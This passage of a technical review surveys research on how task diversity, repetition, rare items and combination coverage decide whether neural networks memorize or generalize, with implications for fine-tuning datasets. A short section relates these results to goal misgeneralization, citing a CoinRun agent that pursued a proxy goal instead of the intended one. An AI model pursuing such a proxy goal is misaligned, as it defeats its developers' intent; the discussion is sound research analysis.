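In the example, going from an intermediate number of tasks to many doubles the penalty and halves the advantage in loss, which makes the wait 16 times as long. As more tasks bring the two predictors' answers closer together, ΔL approaches zero and the wait approaches infinity.

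Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants α, β and γ to a subset of training conditions and used them to predict the networks' outputs in the rest. In the regression task, the predictions explained on average 97% of the variance across many combinations of network width, prompt length and task dimension. In the urn problem, the time before generalization faded grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks, as the formula implies, although the last two measured points deviated from the predicted curve.

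The fit is impressive, but it comes from problems where two predictors explain nearly everything the network does. The researchers also consider it a serious limitation that they assume a program's length is linked to how hard it is to implement in a transformer. The equation describes which of the two solutions dominates, but not how gradient descent selects between them.

### Does generalization last above the threshold?

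The two accounts differ on what happens with many tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that more data brought the network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues report that in their urn experiments, the network drifted slowly towards the memorizing predictor even with many tasks. Both could be right if a network first perfects the general rule and learns the individual tasks only much later. The threshold would then depend on the length of training as well as on the data.

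A theory by Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, supports this reading. They analyze the urn problem in the form of documents. Each document has one of *M* topics, and a topic is a set of probabilities for the *V* words in the vocabulary. The best rule for unfamiliar topics is to count words and add one to each count:

$$P(\text{next word} = a) = \frac{\text{count}(a) + 1}{t + V},$$

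where *t* is the number of words so far. The best rule for the training topics is to work out which one the document has and use its stored probabilities.

The second rule requires the network to learn roughly *M* × *V* numbers, and no learner can estimate them well from fewer training words than that. With 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32, that is about 16,000 words. The counting rule belongs to a family with only *V*² parameters, so the amount of data needed to learn it doesn't depend on the number of topics. With enough topics, the network learns the counting rule first, and the interval before it switches to the stored topics grows in proportion to *M*.

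One-layer transformers matched both predictions, with no constants fitted to their behavior. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the network must eventually stop using the general rule as the training data grow, unless something limits the network or its training. They also object to calling the later solution "memorizing", because the network stores the topics rather than the documents and still generalizes to new documents on those topics. This objection is useful for designing training data, because a model can avoid memorizing any individual example and still fail on every task outside its training set.

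### More tasks, or less data for each?

Adding tasks either increases the total number of examples or leaves fewer examples of each task, so the effect of more tasks is easy to confuse with the effect of changing the amount of data. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) derives the exact course of training for a very simple attention model with 110 weights. With 10 training tasks, the training loss fell almost to zero while the loss on new tasks rose. With 100 tasks, both losses fell. But each task had exactly one prompt, so the second model had ten times as many examples as well as tasks, and the comparison can't show which increase helped.

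*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) tries to separate the effect of the number of tasks from the effect of the amount of data per task. In its main experiment, a group of rarer tasks together made up a tenth of the training data, so adding tasks to the group shrank each one's share. As in the regression experiments, the network changed how it inferred tasks once there were enough of them. When further runs gave each rare task more data, it took more tasks to produce the change. The paper attributes the change to the shrinking data per task, not to the number of tasks itself.

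If that holds more widely, the advice to use more tasks is incomplete, because the outcome also depends on whether the model sees each task often enough to make storing it worthwhile. This also fits Cagnetta and Christensen's theory, in which the model relies on stored topics once there is enough data to estimate each of them.

Larger networks can store tasks more easily. In the same paper, increasing the network's width from 32 to 512 moved the change from about 32 rare tasks to nearly 400. Wurgaft and colleagues also found more memorization in transformers with wider feedforward layers, which process each position separately. Their fitted β, and with it the penalty for complexity, fell as width increased. Raventós and colleagues saw no such effect, but they varied size in only one way and don't rule out a more general dependence on capacity. The evidence so far suggests that a larger model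 may need more tasks, or fewer repetitions of each, to keep it from specializing.

### Two circuits and two thresholds

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for the competing solutions inside the network. Each task was a Markov chain, which moves among ten states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. A two-layer transformer saw a sequence of states from one chain and predicted the next state. To find which connections the network depended on, the researchers replaced the signal along each one with its average and measured how much the predictions changed.

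The general solution, which works for any chain, uses an *induction head*, a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence and predicts whatever tended to follow them. The memorizing solution uses a circuit the researchers call a *task recognition head*. It averages information about all the jumps in the sequence into one vector that identifies the chain, and later layers turn this vector into the chain's stored probabilities. When the researchers inserted the vector from one chain's sequence while the network was processing a sequence from another chain, the network predicted according to the first chain.

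When trained on fewer than about 94 chains, the network never develops the general circuit for predicting jumps. With between about 94 and 7,000 chains, it develops the circuit and generalizes, but later switches to memorizing. With more than about 7,000, Gibson and colleagues expect it to generalize indefinitely.

They attribute the lower threshold to a race between the induction head and memorization. The induction head takes about as long to form however many chains there are, but memorizing takes longer when there are more of them. The circuit that predicts better early on receives more of the training signal, so it improves further and leaves less for the other to learn from. To test this, the researchers slowed the learning of the induction head without changing the architecture, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving the network each chain's identity,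 the threshold rose tenfold.

Near the threshold, chance determines whether a network develops the induction head during training. The researchers trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains, varying only the random seed. Some developed the induction head quickly and others had not by the end of training, with few in between.

The upper threshold seems to come from the network's capacity. In a stripped-down version of the memorizing circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns the identifying vector into probabilities cut the number of chains the circuit could usefully store by a factor of ten. The figure of 7,000 is less certain, because it is extrapolated from how long networks with fewer chains take to start memorizing. A second extrapolation, from the share of chains that networks memorize, gives about 5,000. According to Cagnetta and Christensen, a capacity limit like this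 is one of the constraints that can make generalization last.

### Coverage of the task space

The experiments so far drew training and test tasks from the same distribution. Fine-tuning sets are rarely that representative of what users will ask for. A set might contain thousands of different tasks that all fall within a narrow range of user requests, so the number of tasks would overstate its diversity.

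*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) varies how much of the space of possible tasks the training covers. It again uses linear regression, this time in ten dimensions, with task vectors of length one, which form the surface of a sphere. The training tasks come from a cap around one pole, and the angle φ from the pole to the edge of the cap measures coverage. At 15° all the tasks are similar, at 90° they cover half the sphere, and at 180° all of it. Every prompt uses a newly drawn task, so the number of tasks is not limited.

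With caps smaller than about 120°, the networks did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. With caps of about 120° or larger, they did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. With noisy targets, the change came at about 135°. It came at the same angle for networks with two, three and ten layers, and for tasks with different numbers of dimensions.

As in Raventós and colleagues' experiment, the networks do this by departing from the best solution for their training data, because the statistically optimal estimator for tasks from a cap never guesses a vector outside it. Given only a few examples, networks trained on small caps predicted tasks inside the cap better than ordinary least squares, the standard general method. Specialization can therefore make better use of limited information, as long as the tasks stay familiar.

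The angle can make the networks seem to extrapolate further than they do. A 120° cap covers three quarters of the sphere's surface in three dimensions, but about 94% of it in ten. Success on the remaining tasks is still notable because they are the least like the center of the training set. But it required wide coverage, and training on half the sphere was not enough for full generalization.

To see how coverage interacts with the number of tasks, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more networks with between 4 and 2,048 training tasks and caps of different sizes. They found three outcomes:

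- With too few tasks, the networks failed on new tasks even inside the cap.
- With many tasks from a small cap, they handled new tasks inside the cap but not outside it.
- With many tasks from a large cap, they handled tasks across the whole sphere.

Neither kind of diversity could fully replace the other, because a few tasks spread over a large area left gaps, and a network trained on many tasks from a small area learned only about that area.

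Similar transitions appeared at about 135° in a classification problem, and at 60° or 135° in regression with a small nonlinear network as the hidden rule, depending on how the researchers drew the network's parameters. The angle depends on the problem, so it gives no general rule for how much coverage is enough. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces that tasks come from, and also finds that enough diversity allows generalization to regions where the training distribution has no tasks. Its theory suggests that the network first learns the structure the tasks share, and then learns their differences much faster.

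There is also evidence that this generalization has limits. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-2 model on mathematical functions unlike those in its training. The model tended to behave as if it had selected the function from its training that best fit the examples in the prompt. This is compatible with the sphere experiments, where every unseen task was still a linear function, so the rule the network had learned remained correct. Goddard and colleagues also cite other studies in which transformers failed when the relationship between inputs and answers changed, or when the new tasks were at right angles to all the training tasks. Wide task coverage appears to help a network apply a rule to more cases, but there is much less evidence that it teaches rules the training data didn't require.

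### An algorithm is not a goal

These results are hard to apply to language models. In regression, each task is a vector, so researchers can count tasks and measure the angle between them. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is much less clear how to divide a body of text into tasks. A thousand customer-service chats might be a thousand tasks, or one task with a thousand examples, depending on what the model treats as the same. Experiments on instruction diversity in language models therefore have to define a task first. The thresholds above also come from small networks trained from scratch, so none of them can serve as a target for the size of a fine-tuning set.

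The analogy to learning goals is limited because the regression networks learn an algorithm for turning examples into a prediction, not an outcome to pursue by varied means. Both candidate solutions are ways to predict *y* accurately, and they differ only in their assumptions about the tasks. The experiments therefore show when a network stops relying on the particular tasks it has seen, but not which of several general goals it would adopt.

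The equation of Wurgaft and colleagues suggests why more tasks might not settle that choice. If an intended goal and a proxy goal lead to the same behavior on every training task, their losses are equal, so ΔL stays at zero however many such tasks the designers add. Only the complexity term remains, and it favors the goal that is simpler to represent. The equation was not built for goals, but CoinRun fits this pattern. A steady supply of new levels did not teach the agent to go for the coin, because both goals led to the same behavior in every level.

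## Repetition, rare items and the mix of rules and facts

Even when a dataset covers a single task, a network trained on it may either memorize the examples or learn the rule behind them. Which one happens depends on how many distinct examples there are, how often each one appears, and how many of them follow a rule. The clearest experiments use arithmetic tables, because researchers can hide part of a table and see whether the network fills it in correctly.

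### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on such tables, including one for division modulo 97. (In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 90 + 10 is 3 modulo 97.) The researchers gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to learn how the numbers relate from the equations alone. They trained it on half of the table and tested it on the rest.

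The network got nearly all of the training equations right within 1,000 steps. It improved very little on the hidden equations until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to do equally well on them. This delayed generalization is called *grokking*. Anyone who had stopped the run at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorize.

The delay depends on how much of the table the network is trained on. In a table of permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries available for training, removing another 1% raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes the time to generalize five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training equations stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With much more data, the delay mostly disappeared, and accuracy on training and hidden equations rose together. On a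 more complicated formula, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the network did not generalize within the training time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network learns when it groks. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers becomes adding two angles. Its score for a candidate answer *c* is approximately a weighted sum of the terms

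$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113},$$

for five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If *c* is correct, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or 113, and all five cosines equal 1. A wrong answer may do well on one of them but rarely on all five. For example, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998 from the *k* = 14 term, almost as much as the correct answer, but −0.99 from the *k* = 35 term.

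This procedure doesn't refer to the training pairs, so it works on every pair in the table. Removing the five frequencies from the network's output reduced its performance to chance, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%.

Because they knew the algorithm, they could also track it during training. For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training set), the network memorized. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the rotation mechanism grew steadily, although accuracy on hidden pairs did not improve. Accuracy jumped only after that, as the network lost its memorized answers.

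*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar periodic features in an image-generating model that learned modular addition. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can lead to different circuits for the same task. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the delay outside arithmetic, on images, language and molecules, and also eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

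### Why storage gets more expensive

Why would a network that already gets every training example right switch to a different solution? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the switch to weight decay, the penalty on large weights. With weight decay, training minimizes

$$\text{training loss} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Even when every answer is right, the network can lower the first term by giving the right answers higher scores, but this usually takes larger weights. A solution is *efficient* if it produces high scores with small weights. Grokking occurs when the memorizing solution is quicker to learn but the general one is more efficient. The network memorizes first, and weight decay then gradually shifts it to the cheaper solution.

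Whether the rule or memorization needs less weight depends on the size of the dataset. When a new example is added to the training set, a network that uses the rule already predicts it and doesn't have to change. A network that has memorized the other examples probably gets the new one wrong and needs extra weight to store it. The weight needed to memorize therefore grows with the number of examples, while the weight needed for the rule stays the same.

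As a simplified illustration, let the rule cost *G* (in squared weight size, for a given level of confidence), and let each stored example cost *s*. Memorizing *D* examples then costs *sD*, and the two solutions cost the same at the *critical dataset size*

$$D_{\rm crit} = \frac{G}{s}.$$

If the rule takes as many resources as storing 1,000 examples, memorizing is more efficient for a dataset of 500 and the rule is more efficient for a dataset of 5,000. The resources actually needed for memorizing don't have to grow linearly with the dataset, as long as they keep growing. Only distinct examples count towards *D*, so going through the same 500 examples a hundred times doesn't change the comparison.

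Varma and colleagues tested memorization and the rotation algorithm separately. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorize, needed larger weights to reach the same scores, while networks that had learned only the rotation algorithm did not.

The theory also predicted that a network that has learned the rule from a large dataset should lose it if training continues on a subset below the critical size, because memorizing then becomes the more efficient solution. Nobody had reported this effect before the researchers found it and named it *ungrokking*. On small subsets, accuracy on sums held out of training fell from 100% to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The drop was abrupt as the subset shrank, and the strength of the weight decay barely affected the subset size at which it happened. Many other arithmetic and permutation tasks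 gave similar results.

Close to the critical size, the two solutions can coexist. Of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with middling accuracy on hidden sums. The task alone doesn't fix the critical size. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that had already learned the rule kept about that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. The researchers call a single critical size an oversimplification.

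A larger gap in the account is that grokking can happen without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself is also biased toward efficient solutions, though more weakly. They also note that their explanation relies on there being no solutions between full memorization and the full rule. Language models often learn something in between, such as the arithmetic heuristics in Llama3-8B.

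In grokking, a model memorizes first and generalizes later, the reverse of the transient generalization in the previous section. The order probably differs because memorizing has no advantage in training loss here. In modular arithmetic both solutions fit the training data perfectly, so the penalty on the weights can determine which one the model ends up with.

### Common items, rare items and clusters

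In these arithmetic experiments, every training equation appears equally often. In natural text, by contrast, a few words are common, most are rare, and a rare word that appears once in a document is likely to appear there again. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) examines how such patterns affect what a network stores.

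The experiment used handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight labeled images, followed by a ninth for the network to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels. If the character had already appeared in the sequence, the network could also copy its label from there. Copying is the more general solution because it works for characters that were never in the training data.

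Two tests distinguished between the solutions. One used new characters with arbitrary labels, where only copying works. The other used familiar characters that were missing from the rest of the sequence, where only stored labels help.

In *bursty* sequences, the character to be labeled appeared three times among the eight examples. Training on more of these sequences made the network better at copying labels and worse at recalling stored ones. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. Copying emerged only when the data had both bursty sequences and many rare characters. More varied drawings of each character also favored copying, because they made labels harder to store than to copy.

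So far, no network had been good at both. The researchers then made some characters much more common than others, following Zipf's law:

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}},$$

where *x* is a character's rank and α sets the skew. At α = 0, all 12,800 characters in this experiment were equally rare, and the networks copied but stored nothing. With a strong skew, they stored the common characters and lost the ability to copy. At α = 1, they did both well. The ten most common characters then make up about 29% of the draws, while the 10,000th appears about once in 100,000. The common characters appeared often enough to store, and the long tail of rare ones kept copying useful.

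Natural languages also have a skew of about 1, but the researchers caution that the best value may depend on the training setup. The networks didn't store the rare characters at any skew. A mixed dataset can therefore teach a general procedure along with some common facts, but it may not teach the rare ones.

Architecture matters too, since recurrent networks of the same size never learned to copy from these data. Some of the transformers copied at first but relied more on stored labels as training continued.

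### Rules with exceptions

A language model can use a rule to turn "jump" into "jumped", but it has to memorize irregular forms such as "went". Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, studied this mix of rules and exceptions by training networks on half of a modular addition table, with the answers to 35% of the training sums replaced by random labels.

Without weight decay or similar measures, a network could learn the rule and the exceptions together. It answered nearly all the held-out sums correctly and also reproduced the wrong labels. Neurons with strongly periodic weights computed the sum, and the rest stored the exceptions. When the researchers removed the least periodic neurons, the network stopped reproducing the wrong labels but still did well on the other sums.

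With suitable weight decay, the network first learned both the rule for the sums and the exceptions, which were sums with wrong labels, and then dropped the exceptions. Its training accuracy fell to about 65% because it now gave the correct answers to those sums. If there was too little data or too many labels were wrong, the network memorized everything and never learned the rule.

A few distinguishing cases may therefore not be enough to correct a proxy goal. A network might store them as exceptions to the proxy, or ignore them, without changing its general rule. The arithmetic experiment doesn't test this directly, but it shows that a network can do either when the exceptions are arbitrary.

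Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, worked out mathematically when a learner can do both. Each input *x* is a random vector of *d* numbers, with the label

$$y = \begin{cases} \operatorname{sign}(w_\star \cdot x) & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon \ \text{(a rule case)},\\ +1 \text{ or } -1 \text{ at random} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon \ \text{(a fact)}. \end{cases}$$

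The learner doesn't know *w*⋆ or which labels are facts. Its two scores are its error on new rule cases and its error in recalling the facts from training.

A linear model can't do well on both the rule and the facts. If its weights match *w*⋆ exactly, it gets the rule right but half of the facts wrong, since their labels don't depend on *w*⋆. Changing the weights to fit the facts makes the model less accurate on the rule.

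A model with many more parameters has a way out. The researchers analyzed kernel regression, which bases its predictions on how similar an input is to each training example. Its behavior in their setting depends on just two numbers, so a simple similarity function can stand in for many others:

$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2.$$

Here ρ is 1 for two identical inputs and close to 0 for two unrelated ones when *d* is large. Squaring makes a small number much smaller (0.05 becomes 0.0025), so the second term has little effect on new inputs but acts at full strength on a training example itself. The model can use this term to store individual facts and the first term to represent the rule.

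Any model with some of the second term can recall all the facts if the penalty on its weights is small enough. The harder question is whether it can do so without getting worse at the rule. With a squared-error loss, it can match the best rule accuracy available to these methods and recall every fact if

$$\frac{\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2} = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1.$$

The required ratio is about 0.94 when 10% of the labels are facts and 5.3 when half are. With a smaller ratio, the model needs a larger penalty to learn the rule as well as possible, and it then forgets some facts. With a larger ratio, it recalls the facts but learns the rule less accurately.

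Facts in the data still slow learning of the rule. With plenty of data, quadrupling the number of examples only halves the error on the rule, whereas an ideal learner that targeted only the rule would cut it to a quarter.

Unlike ordinary neural networks, kernel models can't change their features during training. To see whether this matters, Farné and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs and also to memorize random labels for 1,228 pictures of cars. They then froze each network's features and refitted only its final layer. With random, untrained features, the final layer that did best on new cats and dogs got many of the car labels wrong. With features learned by a four-layer network, the final layer that did best on new cats and dogs still got every car label right. But cars look unlike cats and dogs, which may have made the memorized labels easier to keep separate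 than exceptions scattered among the cats and dogs.

### Practice makes memorizing faster

A model's earlier training can also affect how quickly it stores new examples. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each. The sequences had no pattern, so the networks could predict the next bit only by memorizing. The networks could store roughly 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter, so each sequence took up the capacity of roughly 100 to 200 parameters.

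Some sequences appeared far more often than others. The rare ones took longer to reach the threshold for memorization (90% average accuracy) but needed fewer presentations. This suggested that the networks were getting better at memorizing as training went on. To test this, the researchers replaced the whole training set with new random sequences after 40,000 steps. Accuracy fell to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after seeing them once. The researchers call this effect *meta-memorization*.

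In the one-layer models, the attention layer seems to learn a reusable way of identifying sequences, while the feedforward layers store their contents. By the end of training on the second set, the networks had forgotten the first. When the researchers put the old feedforward weights back and kept the new attention weights, recall of the first set rose above chance again.

Random bits are an extreme case, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the effect is stronger or weaker when the data also contain patterns. But large language models store a lot of arbitrary information during pretraining, so they may have had some of this practice before fine-tuning.

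### Repeating a small fine-tuning set

A developer with 500 examples might train on them for 20 epochs, which gives the model 10,000 presentations but only 500 distinct examples. The experiments above provide only indirect evidence about the effects of this repetition, because none of them involved fine-tuning a large pretrained language model on a small, repeated dataset.

In the efficiency account, repetition gives training more time to reach whichever solution is already more efficient, without making the rule more efficient relative to memorizing. Many epochs could therefore help generalization if the dataset is above its critical size, as in grokking, and hurt it if the dataset is below that size. Ungrokking is the closest parallel to the harmful case, since those networks had already learned the general rule and lost it through further training on a small part of the same data. With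 meta-memorization, a large pretrained model might need only a few epochs to memorize the examples.

There are also reasons to expect less damage. A pretrained model may already have features that make the intended rule easy to use, which would lower the critical size. This fits the ungrokking results, in which networks that already knew the rule needed less than half as many examples to keep a given accuracy as the network trained from scratch needed to reach it. Varma and colleagues also continued training until accuracy settled, while a fine-tuning run may stop much earlier. Their figure of 800 to 1,000 examples can't be used to estimate how many a language model needs.

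So when the number of training steps is fixed and the aim is to teach a rule, new examples seem better than more repetitions. But a model can't infer facts such as an arbitrary product name or an exception to a policy from other examples, so repeating those items may be right even when repeating the rest of the dataset is not.

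## Variety of wording and coverage of combinations

A model that has learned a fact or rule may still be unable to use it outside the kind of text where it appeared in training. Suppose a company fine-tunes a customer-service model on its refund policy, and every example is a formal email. The model could learn the policy itself, or only how to write formal emails that apply it. Both fit the examples, so the company can't tell which the model learned until a customer asks about refunds in a casual chat. To make the policy reusable, the company has to present it in enough different contexts that the model can't learn to apply it in just one.

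Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, define compositional generalization as responding correctly to new combinations of familiar parts. A model that does this for every valid combination, whichever ones were in its training data, generalizes *systematically*. In an example from Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, an agent learns to push green boxes and jump over red ones, and then has to jump over green boxes and push red ones. A slightly larger version has three actions and three colors:

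| | Green box | Red box | Blue box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | trained | trained | held out |
| Jump over | held out | trained | trained |
| Walk around | held out | held out | trained |

Every action and every color appears in training, but four of the nine combinations don't. An agent that has learned the actions and colors as separate parts can handle all nine, while an agent that has stored five routines can handle only those five. If the training data contained only push green, jump over red, and walk around blue, the agent could ignore the action named in its instructions and choose its action from the color alone.

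### Facts crossed with templates

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, measured how many cells of such a grid a network needs in its training data. They trained small transformers on artificial 50-token sequences, each combining a fact with a template. A fact is a pair of tokens, a source and a target, like a country and its capital. A template represents a way of phrasing things, and consists of two positions reserved for the fact and a Markov chain that generates filler tokens.

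There were 100 facts and 10 templates, so 1,000 possible pairings. The researchers varied *diversity*, the share of templates with which each fact appeared in training. Each fact appeared in one template at a diversity of 0.1 and in nine at 0.9. Each fact and each template came up about equally often at every setting, so only the combinations changed. In the test, the network received the first half of a sequence, including the source token, and had to complete it with the right target in the right place.

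Every network eventually reached perfect recall on pairings from training, though it took longer at higher diversity. On held-out (OOD) pairings, recall depended on whether the fact's position varied between templates. When it did, networks with a diversity of 0.2 or less made severe recall errors that more training didn't fix. When the fact was always in the same position, low diversity only delayed recall slightly, because the network could use the position to find the fact. Low diversity could also damage fluency. If templates differed in their filler statistics, long training at a diversity below 0.3 made the network's filler tokens less and less like those of the template it was completing.

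The best level of diversity depended on how long the networks were trained. After about 3,000 steps, networks with intermediate diversity recalled facts best in new templates. They had seen each fact in enough contexts to separate it from the template, but not so many that learning stalled. High-diversity networks learned more slowly at first but had caught up by 16,000 steps. By also testing recall in familiar contexts, a developer can tell whether a network needs more diversity or more training. Low-diversity networks had nearly perfect recall on familiar pairings and poor recall on new ones, while high-diversity networks that needed more training had poor recall on both.

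Behnia and colleagues then looked for the part of the network that fails. They took a network trained at a diversity of 0.1, froze everything except the unembedding (the last layer, which turns internal features into scores for the next token), and retrained that layer on high-diversity data. This helped very little, so the problem was in the features. The reverse experiment worked perfectly. With frozen features from a high-diversity network, the last layer could learn from low-diversity data and still generalize. But when they let those features continue to train on the low-diversity data, performance dropped.

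They also trained networks on low-diversity data using components taken from a successful network. Using either the attention patterns or the input token embeddings largely repaired the placement of facts and the filler statistics. Recall improved only when they used the unembedding together with one of these. The unembedding alone did not help, but it accounted for the slower learning at high diversity.

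A large pretrained model starts fine-tuning with features it learned from very varied text. In this experiment, features learned from varied data were enough to make up for narrow data, but they deteriorated when training continued to update them, as ordinary fine-tuning does. The networks here had four layers and represented each token with 32 numbers, so the parallel with large models is only suggestive.

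### Connected combinations

Which combinations appear also matters. Schug and colleagues studied this with a *hypernetwork*, a network that generates the weights of another network. For each task, it mixes *M* modules:

$$\omega(z) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} z^{(m)}\,\Theta^{(m)},$$

where Θ⁽ᵐ⁾ is the set of weights in module *m* and *z* specifies how much of each module the task uses. A "teacher" hypernetwork generates the tasks, and a "student" sees only the resulting inputs and outputs. It has to work out the modules for itself.

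Suppose there are six modules and training tasks combine modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, or 5 and 6. The student trains on every module, but it will probably fail on a task that combines 1 and 6. No training task links the first three modules to the last three, so the student can arrange its internal units one way for the first group and a different way for the second without increasing its training loss. Adding tasks that combine modules 3 and 4 forces the two arrangements to match. The training set is then what Schug and colleagues call *connected*, meaning that a path of shared modules leads from any task to any other.

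The five trained cells in the box grid are connected, but the diagonal cells alone are not. With 100 actions and 100 colors, 199 well-chosen combinations out of 10,000 are enough to connect every action and color. The paper proves that the number of training tasks has to grow only in proportion to the number of modules for a student to handle every combination. The proof assumes strict conditions, including unlimited data for each task and a student the same size as the teacher.

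Experiments with limited data supported the theory. When each training task used just one module, the student models did poorly on combinations, even though training covered every module. In another experiment, an agent collected colored objects, and its hidden preferences were sums of up to three of eight basic preferences. Splitting the basic preferences into separate clusters made predictions worse on new combinations, even though training included a comparable number of combinations. Hypernetworks also handled new combinations of a maze, a target object, an action and a quadrant better than two standard non-modular architectures.

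Most language models, like the standard architectures that failed, aren't built from explicit modules. But *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* reports that ordinary networks do generalize across tasks with shared parts when data and model size grow, provided that the training tasks cover enough of the task space. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) attributes this ability in vision models to the variety of the data, not to its amount alone. It reports that wider coverage of combinations leads models to represent concepts as separate components that add together.

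Connection is better seen as a minimum, because it is probably not enough on its own for an ordinary transformer. At a diversity of 0.2 in Behnia and colleagues' experiment, each of the 100 facts linked two randomly chosen templates out of ten. This almost certainly connected all ten templates, yet recall in new templates still failed when positions varied.

### Facts in the right role

A part may also have to appear in each role the model will need it for. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch to combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step. The training data contained *atomic facts*, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and *inferred facts* that follow from two of them, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". These examples are illustrative, and the actual facts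 were random links among 2,000 entities, with 20 facts about each. The network learned 5% of the atomic facts individually but was never trained on an inferred fact that used them.

The network learned to infer new facts from the other 95% of the atomic facts, and it did so sooner when the training data had more inferred facts per atomic fact. With a ratio of 7.2, it fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on new inferences was still below 10%, and took about 50 times as long to reach near-perfect accuracy, a delay known as grokking. With a ratio of 18, it reached 96.7% accuracy on new inferences before it had finished fitting the training data. Increasing the number of entities at a fixed ratio did not have this effect.

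A rough count of stored facts explains why the ratio matters. Let *A* be the number of atomic facts and φ the number of inferred facts per atomic fact. A network that memorizes everything stores (1 + φ)*A* facts. A network that has learned to chain facts stores at most two copies of each atomic fact, for reasons that the next paragraph explains. Memorizing therefore takes at least

$$\frac{(1+\varphi)A}{2A} = \frac{1+\varphi}{2}$$

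times as much storage, which is 4.1 times at a ratio of 7.2 and 9.5 times at a ratio of 18. *A* cancels out, so a larger dataset with the same ratio doesn't favor the rule any more strongly. Wang and colleagues suggest that a critical data distribution, not the critical dataset size of earlier accounts, decides when a network generalizes. The two are hard to separate in modular addition, where adding examples always covers more of the table. The ratio is also a measure of coverage here. Each atomic fact can begin about 19 two-step chains, so a ratio of 7.2 covers roughly 38% of them and a ratio of 18 covers roughly 95%.

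The network never learned to combine the atomic facts that the researchers had set aside, even after 2 million steps. To find out why, the researchers replaced internal activations with activations from altered inputs and tracked the effect on the answer. The lower layers look up the first fact and find the linking entity (Michelle). The upper layers then look up the second fact, so they need their own copy of it. Training favors storing a copy there only if the fact has served as a second step, and the set-aside facts never had.

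A second task, comparison, also requires two facts, such as the ages of two people. The network again generalized only after long training, but this time it also succeeded on the facts the researchers set aside. It looks up both ages in parallel in the lower layers and compares them in the upper layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. Sharing weights between layers, which lets upper layers use what lower layers have stored, improved results on the chaining task.

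Whether training covers enough combinations therefore depends partly on the architecture. A model that writes out its reasoning should be able to avoid the problem, because the intermediate answer becomes part of its input and the second lookup can start from the lower layers. But a model that is taught new facts only as isolated statements may not be able to use them in every kind of inference it makes without writing out the steps.

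### How many instructions?

In instruction tuning, a form of SFT, the grid consists of instructions and the inputs they apply to. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) used an artificial task in which each instruction was a rule for replacing one string of letters with another. They trained small transformers on a fixed total of one million examples and varied the number of different rules.

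The networks never learned to follow new rules when trained on fewer than 300, even with more than 3,000 examples of each training rule. They always did when trained on 1,000 or more, even with only a handful of examples per rule, and the change came abruptly at around 400. Spreading the examples unevenly across rules badly hurt networks trained on 1,000 rules but made little difference with 10,000 or more, presumably because enough rules remained well represented.

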